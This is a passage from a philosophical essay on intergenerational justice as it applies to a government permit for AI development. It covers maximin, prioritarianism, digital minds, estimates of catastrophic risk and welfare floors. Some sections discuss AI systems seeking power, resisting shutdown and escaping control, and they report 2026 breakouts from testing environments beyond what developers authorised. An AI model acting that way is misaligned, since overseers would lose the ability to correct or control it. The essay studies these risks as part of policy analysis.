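In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) defines the worst-off by social position rather than by individual misfortune. He asks what share of primary goods a representative person in each position can expect, then judges the whole society by the lowest position. He can do this without measuring how far that position is below the others, so his method needs much less information than adding up welfare does.

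In *Least-advantaged position*, Mandle and Reidy (2015) explain that Rawls identifies the worst-off group by a description, regardless of who belongs to it. Similarly, we can talk about the tenant of the smallest flat without knowing her name. This helps with later generations, because a government can ask how the poorest people of 2200 will fare without knowing who they will be.

Rawls defines the worst-off group roughly, as people disadvantaged by their family and class, their natural abilities, and their luck in life. In practice, he suggests counting everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median income and wealth. He admits that any such line is somewhat arbitrary.

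Neither line works well across generations. An unskilled worker in 2200 may be richer than a surgeon today, and it is unclear whose median to use. Suppose income follows the welfare figures in the example. If Fast goes badly, two of the three generations are at 10, so the median across all three is 10 and nobody has less than half of it. The median test would then find no disadvantaged group, even though two generations live in ruin.

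Rawls also designed the definition for people who cooperate throughout their lives, which generations that never meet cannot do. But one of his exceptions might cover them. When a society bases unequal basic rights on a characteristic such as sex or race, he treats each group as having its own position, because nobody can change that characteristic. Nobody can change their date of birth either. If a small group used AI to rule permanently, everyone born after the takeover would have fewer rights than people before it, and being born late would be a disadvantaged position in much the same sense.

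### Generations, classes or persons

There is a good case for comparing whole generations. A generation inherits its institutions and its dangerous technologies as a group, and a government can predict the general condition of people in 2200 better than it can predict who will be poor. But averages don't show how wealth is distributed, so a generation of billionaires and beggars could look better off than one in which everyone is comfortable.

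English preferred to compare classes within generations. Suppose the poorest fifth of each generation has the welfare shown below, and that under Steady the first generation's sacrifice falls entirely on its better-off members.

| Option | First generation's poor | Second's | Third's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Steady | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Fast, if it goes well | 25 | 60 | 70 |
| Fast, if it goes badly | 25 | 4 | 4 |

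When maximin compares generations by their averages, it still ranks Hold above Steady. When it compares classes, the two tie because the poorest class has 20 under both. Leximin then ranks Steady higher because the next-poorest class has 30 under Steady and 20 under Hold. So a government can save for later generations without hurting the worst-off if people who can afford it pay.

Gosseries would still object that the government should help today's poor first. Under Steady, the better-off four-fifths each give up 2.5. If transfers cost nothing, the same sacrifice could instead raise the poor of their own time from 20 to 30. If every generation did this under Hold, no class would ever fall below 30, so Hold with transfers would be better than Steady by the maximin standard.

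One could go further and look for the worst-off individuals, whenever they live. Only individuals have welfare in the ordinary sense, and belonging to a prosperous class is little comfort to someone in constant pain. Rawls prefers to compare broad social positions because nobody could weigh the competing claims of so many individuals. Also, over several centuries, some child will die in agony under any policy. If the worst life is about equally bad under all three options, maximin gives no basis for choosing between them.

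A government that cares about individuals may therefore prefer prioritarianism, the view that gains and losses matter more when they affect people at lower levels of well-being (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, 2025). The priority is usually not absolute, which avoids the tie. But trivial benefits to enough well-off people can then outweigh a significant benefit to the worst-off person, as *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* points out.

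### Living people who are old, ill or poor

Some people alive today are in great need, and help that comes in a century will be too late for them. Nick Bostrom finds that giving priority to the worse-off among the living favours developing AI quickly. Rawls's definition of the least advantaged includes the living poor, but he assumes that everyone's health is within the normal range and leaves harder cases aside. A patient who will die this year without a cure may therefore fall outside this group.

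Whether old people belong to the worst-off group depends on whether we judge by their present condition or their whole lives. A dying child is badly off by either measure. A 90-year-old woman with failing kidneys is badly off today, but she has lived six decades longer than someone who dies at 30 in a ruined future.

Counting sick people could reverse the conclusion about the permit. Suppose a disease leaves some living people with a lifetime welfare of 8, and only Fast would cure them in time. If nobody in the ruined generations fell below 10, maximin over persons would favor Fast. But those generations would also include sick people, probably with worse care, and some of them would very likely fall below 8.

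### Before or after the outcome

In many examples, the same person is worst off whatever one chooses. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, adds figures to Thomas Nagel's case of a parent with two children who can move to the city or to a suburb. The children's levels of well-being would be 20 and 10 in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburb. The second child is worse off either way, so the parent knows before deciding whose claim has priority. The government does not know this before deciding, because the first generation is worst off under Steady, and also under Fast if it goes well, but the second and third are worst off if Fast goes badly.

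*Ex ante* maximin compares each generation's expected welfare. Under Fast, the second generation expects (0.8 × 90) + (0.2 × 10) = 74 and the third expects 82, so the first is the worst off at 55. *Ex post* maximin finds the worst-off generation in each outcome. One version then averages those generations' welfare across the outcomes, which gives (0.8 × 55) + (0.2 × 10) = 46 for Fast. The earlier comparison of the three options used a stricter version, which looks only at the worst possible outcome.

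| How maximin treats the gamble | Hold | Steady | Fast | Choice | Chance of ruin below which it chooses Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected welfare of any generation (ex ante) | 50 | 48 | 55 | Fast | 50% |
| Welfare of the worst-off in each outcome, averaged (ex post) | 50 | 48 | 46 | Hold | About 11% |
| Welfare of the worst-off in the worst outcome | 50 | 48 | 10 | Hold | None |

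Utilitarianism permits a chance of ruin of up to about 39 per cent. The ex ante version permits a higher chance because it gives no weight to later generations' losses as long as their prospects stay above the level of the worst-off.

The main argument for the ex ante version is that Fast improves every generation's prospects. It raises expected welfare from 50 under Hold to 55, 74 and 82 for the three generations. If a representative of each generation cared only about that generation's expected welfare, all three would vote for Fast, and a government that chose Hold would be overruling them for the sake of the worst-off among them.

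The argument for the ex post version is that people live with the outcome that occurs. Someone whose welfare is 10 is no better off because her generation once had an 80 per cent chance of 90. A critic can reply that 46 is nobody's welfare or prospect, since it combines the first generation's welfare in one outcome with the later generations' in the other. But it still gives a government an estimate of how badly off the worst-off are likely to be, whoever they are.

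The 74 may not be anybody's prospect either, because people conceived after a disaster are not the ones who would have enjoyed 90 without it (the non-identity problem). In *Priority or equality for possible people?*, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2016) consider choices that affect who will exist but not how many people will. They argue that what matters is a combination of a person's final well-being and her expected well-being conditional on her existence.

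Suppose the two parts count equally. If Fast goes badly, someone who would have existed either way has a conditional expectation of 74 and a final welfare of 10, so her score is 42. Someone who exists only if Fast goes badly scores 10, because she never had any chance of a better life. The ex ante argument for Fast is therefore much weaker for disasters that happen before people are born than for those that happen during their lives.

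A defender of Fast could answer that Rawls describes the worst-off by position, and that the 74 belongs to the position "member of the second generation". But "person born into the ruins" is also a position, and Rawls's interest in where people start life seems to favour it, because anyone born after the disaster starts from 10.

### People who would never exist

Including people who will never exist would make maximin useless. If their welfare counted as zero, every option would leave countless people at zero, and all the options would tie. Rawls avoids this by denying that the original position is a meeting of everyone who could possibly live.

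But leaving them out means that maximin gives no weight to extinction. Suppose that if Fast goes badly, the first generation has welfare of 55 and no descendants. Nobody is then at 10, so the lowest welfare under Fast is 55 whatever happens, and all three versions of maximin select Fast even if extinction is certain. John Q (2026) says in *Utilitarianism* that Rawls's theory avoids the issue of population numbers, but a government cannot avoid it when one of its options might reduce the number to zero.

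Prioritarianism has nearly the opposite problem. Holtug observes in *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People* that prioritarianism seems to favour creating a person at some positive level of welfare over giving the same amount to someone who already has a good life. For example, if the value of a life is the square root of its welfare, creating someone at 10 adds more than four times as much value as raising a living person from 50 to 60. This gives possible people even more weight than total utilitarianism does.

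Possible people might instead matter as a standard of comparison. *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed* (O'Brien 2026) discusses Michael Otsuka's case of two possible people, only one of whom will ever exist. Otsuka thinks prioritarians can explain why it is better for one to exist than the other, but egalitarians cannot, because the two never exist together and so are never unequal. O'Brien disputes this.

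If O'Brien is right, egalitarians can object to Fast even if everyone alive after the disaster is equally poor, because better-off people could have lived in their place. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey also favour equality over priority in choices about who will exist. Nebel, in *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People*, rejects their view and proposes person-affecting prioritarianism.

### Digital minds

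Nobody yet knows whether AI systems can have welfare, but if they can, they could belong to the worst-off group. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that future technology could cause far more suffering than there has ever been on Earth, a possibility they call a suffering risk. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, might build worker programs that feel pain because pain is an efficient way to guide their behaviour. It might also simulate conscious people to study them and then destroy them.

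Sotala and Gloor describe an "astronomical prioritarianism" that considers all minds in the universe and strongly favours helping the worst-off. On this view, Fast's good outcome could become its worst. Suppose the wealth that brings later people to 90 and 100 depends on billions of programs at −50, whose lives are much worse than no life at all. Maximin over all minds would then reject Fast even if it were certain to go well for humans. It would also reject Steady if Steady led to the same use of such programs. The seriousness of this problem depends on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. Sotala and Gloor note that programs that suffer may be less common if suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness.

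In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) considers the opposite possibility, that AI systems will be far better off than humans. He supposes that the resources for one happy human could support ten AI systems, each with a hundred times as much well-being. Total utilitarianism, average utilitarianism and ordinary prioritarianism would then all favour replacing humans with AI. Maximin would too, if humans could die out without suffering, because the worst-off individual in a world of blissful AI systems would be better off than the worst-off individual in any world with people in it.

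Hong's solution is to give priority to the worse-off group, rather than to worse-off individuals. He treats humans and AI systems as two groups and assumes that extra well-being adds less value the more a group already has in total. This gives humans priority, but their share of resources depends heavily on how quickly the added value falls. Humans should get about 0.1 per cent if a group's value is the square root of its total well-being, and half if it is the logarithm.

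Using group totals also has an awkward result, which Hong acknowledges. A small group of rich people can count as worse off than a vast number of poor people, because the poor have more well-being in total. The same could happen between generations. Suppose people in the first generation have a well-being of 55 each, and a ruined generation has ten times as many people at 10 each. The ruined generation's total would be nearly twice as large, so a government using Hong's method would wrongly identify the first generation as the worst off.

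AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) rejects the impartiality between humans and AI systems that creates Hong's problem. It argues that utilitarians at AI companies might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of a universe full of happy AI. It cites a guess by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. The essay recommends Eigenism, the view that people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are.

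In a forum discussion, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, one participant replies that the essay assumes impartiality is wrong because it leads to an unwelcome conclusion, and that slave owners would also have disliked where impartiality led. A utilitarian could still want humans to survive and stay in control, because AI systems may have no well-being or may suffer. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, an earlier critique of Eigenism, objects that Eigenism's illustrative weights make a person's own welfare count about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger's. Eigenism would probably also give people in 2300 very little weight, since they will have little connection with anyone alive now.

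The essay's argument is much stronger against creating blissful AI systems at humans' expense than against protecting AI systems that suffer. A government can prevent suffering in any AI it builds without accepting that it should build as many happy ones as possible. Forethought has published a more far-reaching case for handing important decisions to AI systems that reflect on ethics. Its reply to the worry that this would disenfranchise humans is that the default course would disenfranchise far more beings in expectation. The strength of that reply depends on whether beings who may never exist have a claim to take part.

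### What a definition must specify

A usable definition of the worst-off group has to state which units it compares, what it measures, when the judgement is made and whose existence it takes as given. For example, a government could define the worst-off as the poorest fifth of any generation, ranked by lifetime welfare in the worst possible outcome, assuming that every generation will exist. On the earlier figures for the poorest fifth, this definition favours Steady after leximin breaks its tie with Hold.

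If the government changed only the unit, to the average of a whole generation, it would choose Hold. If it changed only the time of judgement and used expected welfare, it would choose Fast, because the lowest expected welfare would then be 25, for the first generation's poor. It would also choose Fast, narrowly, by 20.8 to 20, if it averaged the welfare of the worst-off class across outcomes.

How we measure advantage matters most when AI helps a regime entrench itself. A population that a dictatorship has trained to be content might rank high if welfare means having one's desires satisfied, but it would rank near the bottom in primary goods, because these include basic liberties. Assuming that every generation will exist lets the government compare generations without knowing who will be born, but it leaves extinction out of the comparison, so the government would need a separate rule for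 extinction.

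## Measuring risk for people who do not yet exist

The example used for the welfare-sharing rules assumed a 20 per cent chance that Fast goes badly. A real government would have to estimate that chance. Someone must first decide what counts as the harm, how likely it is in any one year, how many people face it and for how long, and whether to report the risk to each person or to everyone together. Each choice can greatly change the answer.

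### From a danger to a figure

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite two estimates of Ord's for the next hundred years. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5 per cent, and the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at 0.1 per cent. The choice of which harm to measure therefore changes the risk estimate fifty-fold. Shulman and Thornley are mainly concerned with people now alive, so they count any event that kills at least five billion people as a catastrophe.

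A measure of harm to later generations has to include how long the damage lasts. A death toll is a poor measure because survivors may rebuild after a war, while lasting oppression may kill few people. Bostrom's classification accounts for duration by rating a risk's scope, which can extend from one person to many generations, separately from its severity, which ranges from imperceptible to crushing. Augustine Akah explains this classification in Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations (II)* (2022).

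Most published estimates cover a century, so yearly or ten-year figures have to be calculated from them. Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 17 per cent. Spread evenly over the century, this is about 1.85 per cent per decade. But the danger from AI may be greatest while people are first building very capable systems. If so, an even spread would understate the risk of a permit signed in that period and overstate the risk in later decades.

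How long people are exposed to a risk depends on what the present generation passes on. An AI system that might escape control is dangerous until engineers make it safe or shut it down, but a published method of altering viruses is dangerous for as long as anyone can use it. A government that considered only the next ten years of risk from each, perhaps because its permits last ten years, would miss most of the danger from the method.

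The choice between risk per person and total risk caused a dispute about a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State. Some people feared it might create a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists on a panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, argued from the observed rate of exploding stars that the chance over ten years was below two in 100 million, which is similar to an American's annual risk of dying in a shark attack. But the physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied the figure by the six billion people then alive and got up to 120 expected deaths. He doubted anyone would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The panel's leader, Alvaro de Rujula, called the multiplication "absurd".

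Both figures are correct. Contractualists who refuse to add up small claims will look at the risk per person, and utilitarians at the total. Both are hard to apply to later generations. The risk per person leaves out extinction, because anyone alive in 2300 will have escaped it. The total includes extinction but depends on a guess about how many people would otherwise have lived.

Kent makes such a guess. If ten billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, the destruction of the Earth would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times as many as it would kill at once. He starts from a British rule for nuclear waste, which he interprets as allowing at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. Scaled up to the world's population, the rule would require the yearly risk of global catastrophe to be well below 10⁻¹⁵.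 Including future lives lowers the limit to 10⁻²².

Kent admits that the calculation is crude and that a project's benefits might justify a higher risk. He rejects the complaint that such strict limits would stop all progress, arguing that further research could probably have tightened the bound on the collider's risk considerably before the machine started. That reply is weaker for AI, because it is hard to see how anyone could show that an AI system's risk was below 10⁻²² when the chance of a mistake in the argument would be far larger.

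### Small risks over many generations

If each generation has a probability p of causing a permanent catastrophe, the chance that at least one of n generations causes it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to generations born in consecutive 30-year spans. The last row uses Ord's estimate of a one-in-six existential risk per century.

| Risk per generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
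|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 5.3% | 42% | 99.6% |

These totals matter to later people because the catastrophe is permanent. If people could recover from it within a lifetime, the hundredth generation would face only the 1 per cent risk that it created itself. With permanent damage, there is a 63 per cent chance that someone will have ruined the world or ended humanity by the end of that generation's time. A limit of 1 per cent per generation lets each one impose the same risk, but later generations bear much more. To keep the total over 100 generations to 1 per cent, each could create a risk of only about one in 10,000.

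This accumulation is easy to overlook. The physicists at CERN also claimed that their result made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent replied that their figures were consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time. If each of the 50 million ten-year runs in that period carried the highest risk that the panel's bound allowed, the chance of destruction would be 63 per cent.

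The formula assumes constant risk, but later people may well learn to reduce it. If the first generation's risk is 1 per cent and every later generation halves the risk it inherits, the total never exceeds 2 per cent. A temporary danger that leads to lasting safety can therefore be better for later people than a small danger that never ends. This could count in favour of the AI permit if the system would help people control other dangers. Anyone who makes this argument has to explain why the risk would fall.

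### What an average leaves out

The simplest way to summarise a risk is to multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the results. Akah reports Peter Taylor's objection that this describes real disasters badly. Suppose the government reduced the chance that Fast goes badly from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. The second generation's loss is the amount by which its welfare falls below 50, its level under Hold. That loss is 40 if Fast goes badly and zero if it goes well, so the expected loss is 0.02 × 40 = 0.8. A small tax that lowered everyone's welfare from 50 to 49.2 would have the same expected loss but would not be ruinous.

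A *tail measure* looks only at the bad cases. One of these, which people in finance call expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases. To work it out, one orders the outcomes from worst to best and stops on reaching a total probability of 5 per cent. With Fast, the worst 5 per cent consists of a 2 per cent chance of losing 40 and a 3 per cent chance of losing nothing, so the measure is

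(0.02 × 40 + 0.03 × 0) / 0.05 = 16.

For the tax it is still 0.8, so the measure easily tells the two apart.

This measure can also hide large differences in risk. It reaches 40 when the chance of ruin is 5 per cent and stays there even if the chance rises to 20 per cent or more. For a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin it is only 0.8, so rare catastrophes nearly disappear again unless one looks at a smaller tail, such as the worst 0.1 per cent. A government would do better to publish the probability of ruin and the loss if it happens, alongside any single summary.

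### The atmosphere and the first atomic bomb

Scientists had to judge a risk to everyone's future before the first atomic bomb test, at the Trinity site in New Mexico in July 1945. Some had wondered whether the explosion could start a nuclear reaction in the air and burn up the whole atmosphere. They worried mainly about nitrogen, whose nuclei release energy when they fuse. If this energy heated the surrounding air faster than the air lost heat, the reaction would spread.

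The physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculations in a 1946 report. When uncertain, they assumed the more dangerous case, for example that nitrogen nuclei might react whenever they collided. They still found that the hot air would always lose energy, mainly as radiation, faster than fusion could supply it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started". They conceded that the air might burn in some more complicated way and called further work highly desirable. They wrote a year after the test, so their report does not show exactly what anyone had calculated beforehand.

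The report gives no probability. The well-known figure of "three in a million" comes from a 1959 interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, by the novelist Pearl Buck. According to Kent, Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced this figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary in 2000 that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

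Compton apparently never corrected the interview, so Kent infers that he did consider about three in a million the highest acceptable risk. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk equals roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone born later. Inside Science also quotes the view that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Anyone who held this view considered extinction even worse than a brutal lock-in, though a limit of three in a million still allows some chance of extinction.

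The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but bomb designers made a serious mistake nine years later. They expected Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear test in the Pacific, to release the energy of 6 megatons of TNT. It released 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*). A risk estimate should therefore include the chance that the calculation behind it is wrong. Suppose a calculation puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious error. If the risk given such an error is one in a hundred, the overall risk is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated figure.

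### Where estimates for AI come from

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students have proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* describes the proposal but gives Compton's limit as one in three million, a ninth of the figure in Buck's interview. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark's own estimate for a highly advanced AI is 90 per cent. He argues that it is not enough for companies to say they feel good about their systems, and that if several companies agreed on a method, this would create political pressure for safety rules.

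Nobody has a theory of AI comparable to the physics used to calculate whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, so estimates of AI risk rest mostly on judgement. Shulman and Thornley explain that Ord's 10 per cent estimate comes from multiplying a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20 per cent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divides the problem into more steps and estimates a risk of more than 10 per cent by 2070. Using more steps helps readers see where they disagree, but each step still depends on somebody's judgement.

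In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and varied the wording of the question. For the general question, the median was again 5 per cent, but the mean was about 16 per cent because a minority gave very high figures. When the question specified that the outcome would result from people's inability to control AI, the median was 10 per cent. That question covers only some of the possible causes, so its answer should be no higher than the answer to the general question.

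Researchers who build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting it, and those who worry most may be more willing to answer surveys. Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. By June 2022, results on two of four benchmarks were above the range that forecasters had given with 90 per cent confidence less than a year before. Both surveys also predate the breakouts from testing environments that developers disclosed in 2026.

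The government needs to know how much the permit would add to the danger from AI. Even a perfect survey of this kind would estimate only the total danger, whoever builds the AI and whatever governments do. If the danger is 10 per cent without the permit and 10.5 per cent with it, the permit adds half a percentage point, and almost no survey measures that difference.

### Whether such estimates can support a policy

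Many of the high estimates depend on the idea that AI systems will seek power. Money, computers and freedom from being switched off would help a system achieve whatever goal it has, so it may try to get them at people's expense. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the leading versions of this argument do not prove what they need to.

Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help a system achieve many different goals, that the system would pursue power, and that it would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He points out that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Only the third claim would establish an existential risk, but most of the arguments support the first.

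One argument for the third claim is based on failures in training. For example, engineers trained a simple system to open chests with keys, but it learned to seek keys for their own sake. When keys were plentiful, it ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that language models have a much better grasp of what people want. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

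Another argument rests on a proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in a certain model, most possible sets of goals favour keeping options open, which shutdown would prevent. Thorstad objects that we can learn little about the goals training will produce by counting possible goals. Similarly, a decent person is unlikely to rob an old lady crossing the road, even though there are many ways to harm her and few ways to help her.

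Thorstad's objection to the mathematical argument is stronger than his appeal to GPT-4o, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act with real power. The breakouts of 2026 show that AI systems can go beyond what their developers authorised, though this is very far from trying to disempower humanity. His criticism does not address other dangers, including engineered pandemics and people who use obedient AI to entrench themselves in power. He concludes that the arguments for existential risk from AI need to be strong enough to justify the level of political concern about it.

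In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss a risk. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency room doctors, for comparison, treat many healthy people as possible heart patients so as not to miss a real one. Rough expert probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure for the space shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Engineers warned against launching the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, and it exploded after cold weather damaged the seals on its boosters.

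Price suggests the accident rate in commercial aviation, about one serious accident per ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. It isn't clear what corresponds to a flight. A risk of one in ten million per year adds up to about 0.03 per cent over 100 generations, but the same risk for every copy of a model that people run would soon add up to an enormous one.

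A common objection is that the principle would let anyone block anything by describing a terrible enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Thorstad could say that this begs the question, since he doubts the arguments behind many of those estimates. But doubt does not reduce the risk to one in ten million, and a person would have to be almost certain to ignore it safely. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that AI will not seek power, and who puts the risk at 10 per cent if she is wrong, still faces a risk of 1 per cent.

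Price makes a good case for investigating the danger and spending money on it. He does not show that a government must refuse the permit, because the same low bar applies to disasters that refusal might lead to, such as a preventable pandemic.

### What developers count as severe harm

AI developers have written their own definitions of the harms they mean to prevent. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophic harm.

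These definitions do not exclude people born later, so a weapon that killed thousands of people in 2200 would meet them. But they set no period over which to count deaths and give no weight to lives that extinction would prevent. They also do not distinguish an accident that kills 5,000 people from one that kills everyone, since both reach the threshold. A regime that used AI to rule forever might not reach the threshold if it killed few people and kept the economy running.

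OpenAI comes closest to addressing the interests of later people in its criteria for choosing which risks to track. One criterion requires the harm to be immediate or irremediable, where irremediable means that no feasible measure could repair it. Irremediable harm is roughly what later generations have most reason to fear. But immediate harm also meets the criterion, and irremediable harm must still be severe, measured in deaths, injuries or dollars.

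### What the interests of living people already justify

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They estimate that an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

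They propose measures including better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new diseases, arms control and research on AI safety. These would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they assume that the measures would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, this would save about 181,500 American lives on average. American agencies value a life saved through small reductions in risk at between about $7 million and $16.5 million. At the lowest value, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7 per cent. About 80 per cent of the discounted benefit, $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone exceeds the cost.

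Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley think are more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs. The weak point is their estimate of how much the measures would reduce the risk. They support it mainly by asking readers to imagine a thousand versions of the present world and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. The estimate does have some room for error, because on the cautious figures the measures would still be worthwhile for living Americans if they reduced the risk by only 0.08 percentage points.

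The same method also gives the cost of creating a risk. If the AI permit raised the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by one percentage point, the expected cost to Americans would be almost $13 trillion before discounting, even at the lowest value of a life. A government that followed its own methods would therefore grant such a permit only if it expected very large benefits.

Shulman and Thornley also claim that this approach would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy that gave enormous weight to future generations. The best measures against extinction also protect the living, and further spending achieves less and less. They imagine a 10 per cent chance that an engineered disease escapes and a 10 per cent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. A programme that halves the chance of escape reduces the total risk by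 half a percentage point. If another programme has already halved the chance that an escape causes catastrophe, the reduction is only a quarter of a percentage point.

Their argument works well for dangers that threaten both living and later people, but badly for dangers that threaten only later people. In Parfit's example, buried nuclear waste would harm nobody for centuries, so counting only living people would justify burying it for a slight gain in their comfort. Counting later people at standard discount rates would hardly help, since at 7 per cent a year a life saved a century from now counts for less than 1/800 of a life saved today.

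Shulman and Thornley accept that refuges, where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, would do little for most people now alive. In measuring citizens' willingness to pay for refuges, they would include what citizens would pay out of moral concern for the future. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. The protection future people received would then depend on how much people alive today chose to pay for it.

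## A minimum level of future welfare as a limit on development

If protection for future people depends on how much living people will pay for it, a generation that cares little about the future may leave them very little. A welfare floor sets a minimum level of future welfare in advance. It rules out options that would fall below that level and leaves the government to choose among the rest by some other principle.

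### The rule and what it selects

The rule has two steps. A government may choose an option only if

P(W ≥ f for every later generation) ≥ 1 − ε,

where W is a generation's welfare, f is the floor and ε is the risk limit. Among the options that pass, the government then chooses by another principle, such as the largest total. Suppose f is 45 and ε is 5 per cent.

| Option | Chance that both later generations stay at 45 or above | Passes? | Expected total |
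|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 100% | Yes | 150 |
| Steady | 100% | Yes | 178 |
| Fast | 80% | No | 211 |

A government that adds up welfare would choose Fast without the floor and Steady with it. If it used maximin between generations for the second step, it would choose Hold. The floor excludes the gamble of Fast but doesn't determine how much living people should do for later people beyond the minimum.

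The risk limit matters more here than the exact level of the floor, since any floor above 10 and up to 50 gives the same result. Fast would pass if safety work cut its chance of going badly from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, but larger benefits would not help it pass. With that lower risk, its expected total would be 236.5, so the government would choose it.

These figures are averages for whole generations. The poorest fifth of each generation is at 20 under both Hold and Steady, so a floor of 45 for them would exclude every option. To exclude only Fast, their floor would have to be above 4 and no higher than 20.

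As stated, the rule protects only later generations, so a government could impoverish living people to benefit future ones. Timmer (2024), in *Intergenerational Justice and Freedom from Deprivation*, describes views on which it is unjust to make future people prosperous by causing deprivation now. Applying the minimum to the first generation too addresses this concern, and Steady still passes because it leaves that generation at 48.

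The risk limit covers all later generations together, which makes it much stricter than a separate limit for each. If each of 100 later generations had an independent 1 per cent chance of falling below the floor, each would meet a 5 per cent limit on its own, but the chance of at least one falling below the floor would be about 63 per cent.

The rule is a version of the sufficiency view, on which justice requires everyone to have enough. Meyer and Roser distinguish a strong form of that view, in which any improvement for people below the threshold outweighs any improvement for people above it, from a weak form, in which large enough benefits to people above it can outweigh smaller benefits to people below it. They find ordinary prioritarianism plausible among contemporaries but defend the strong view between generations. They argue that if there are enough future people, prioritarianism could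 require living people to lose a great deal so that later people who are already well off gain a little.

Living people usually impose a risk of harm on later people rather than certain harm. In *Risk-Averse Sufficientarianism*, Meyer and Stelzer (2018) therefore defend a version of the weak view that is especially cautious about risks to later people's rights. The floor rule treats risk more bluntly, excluding any option above the limit.

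### Keeping the floor within reach

A generation can make the minimum level of welfare impossible to sustain long before anyone falls below it. Suppose that a village plants whatever grain it does not eat, that each sack planted yields two, and that people need to eat 30 sacks a season. With 60 sacks, the village can eat 30, plant 30 and have 60 again next season, and it can repeat this indefinitely. With 50 sacks, everyone can still eat enough in the first season, but the village will have 40 sacks the next season and only 20 the season after, when people will go hungry.

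In mathematics, the *viability kernel* is the set of starting points from which some course of action can satisfy every limit. For the village, the kernel is 60 sacks or more. A village with 80 sacks can eat anything from 30 to 50 this season and stay in the kernel.

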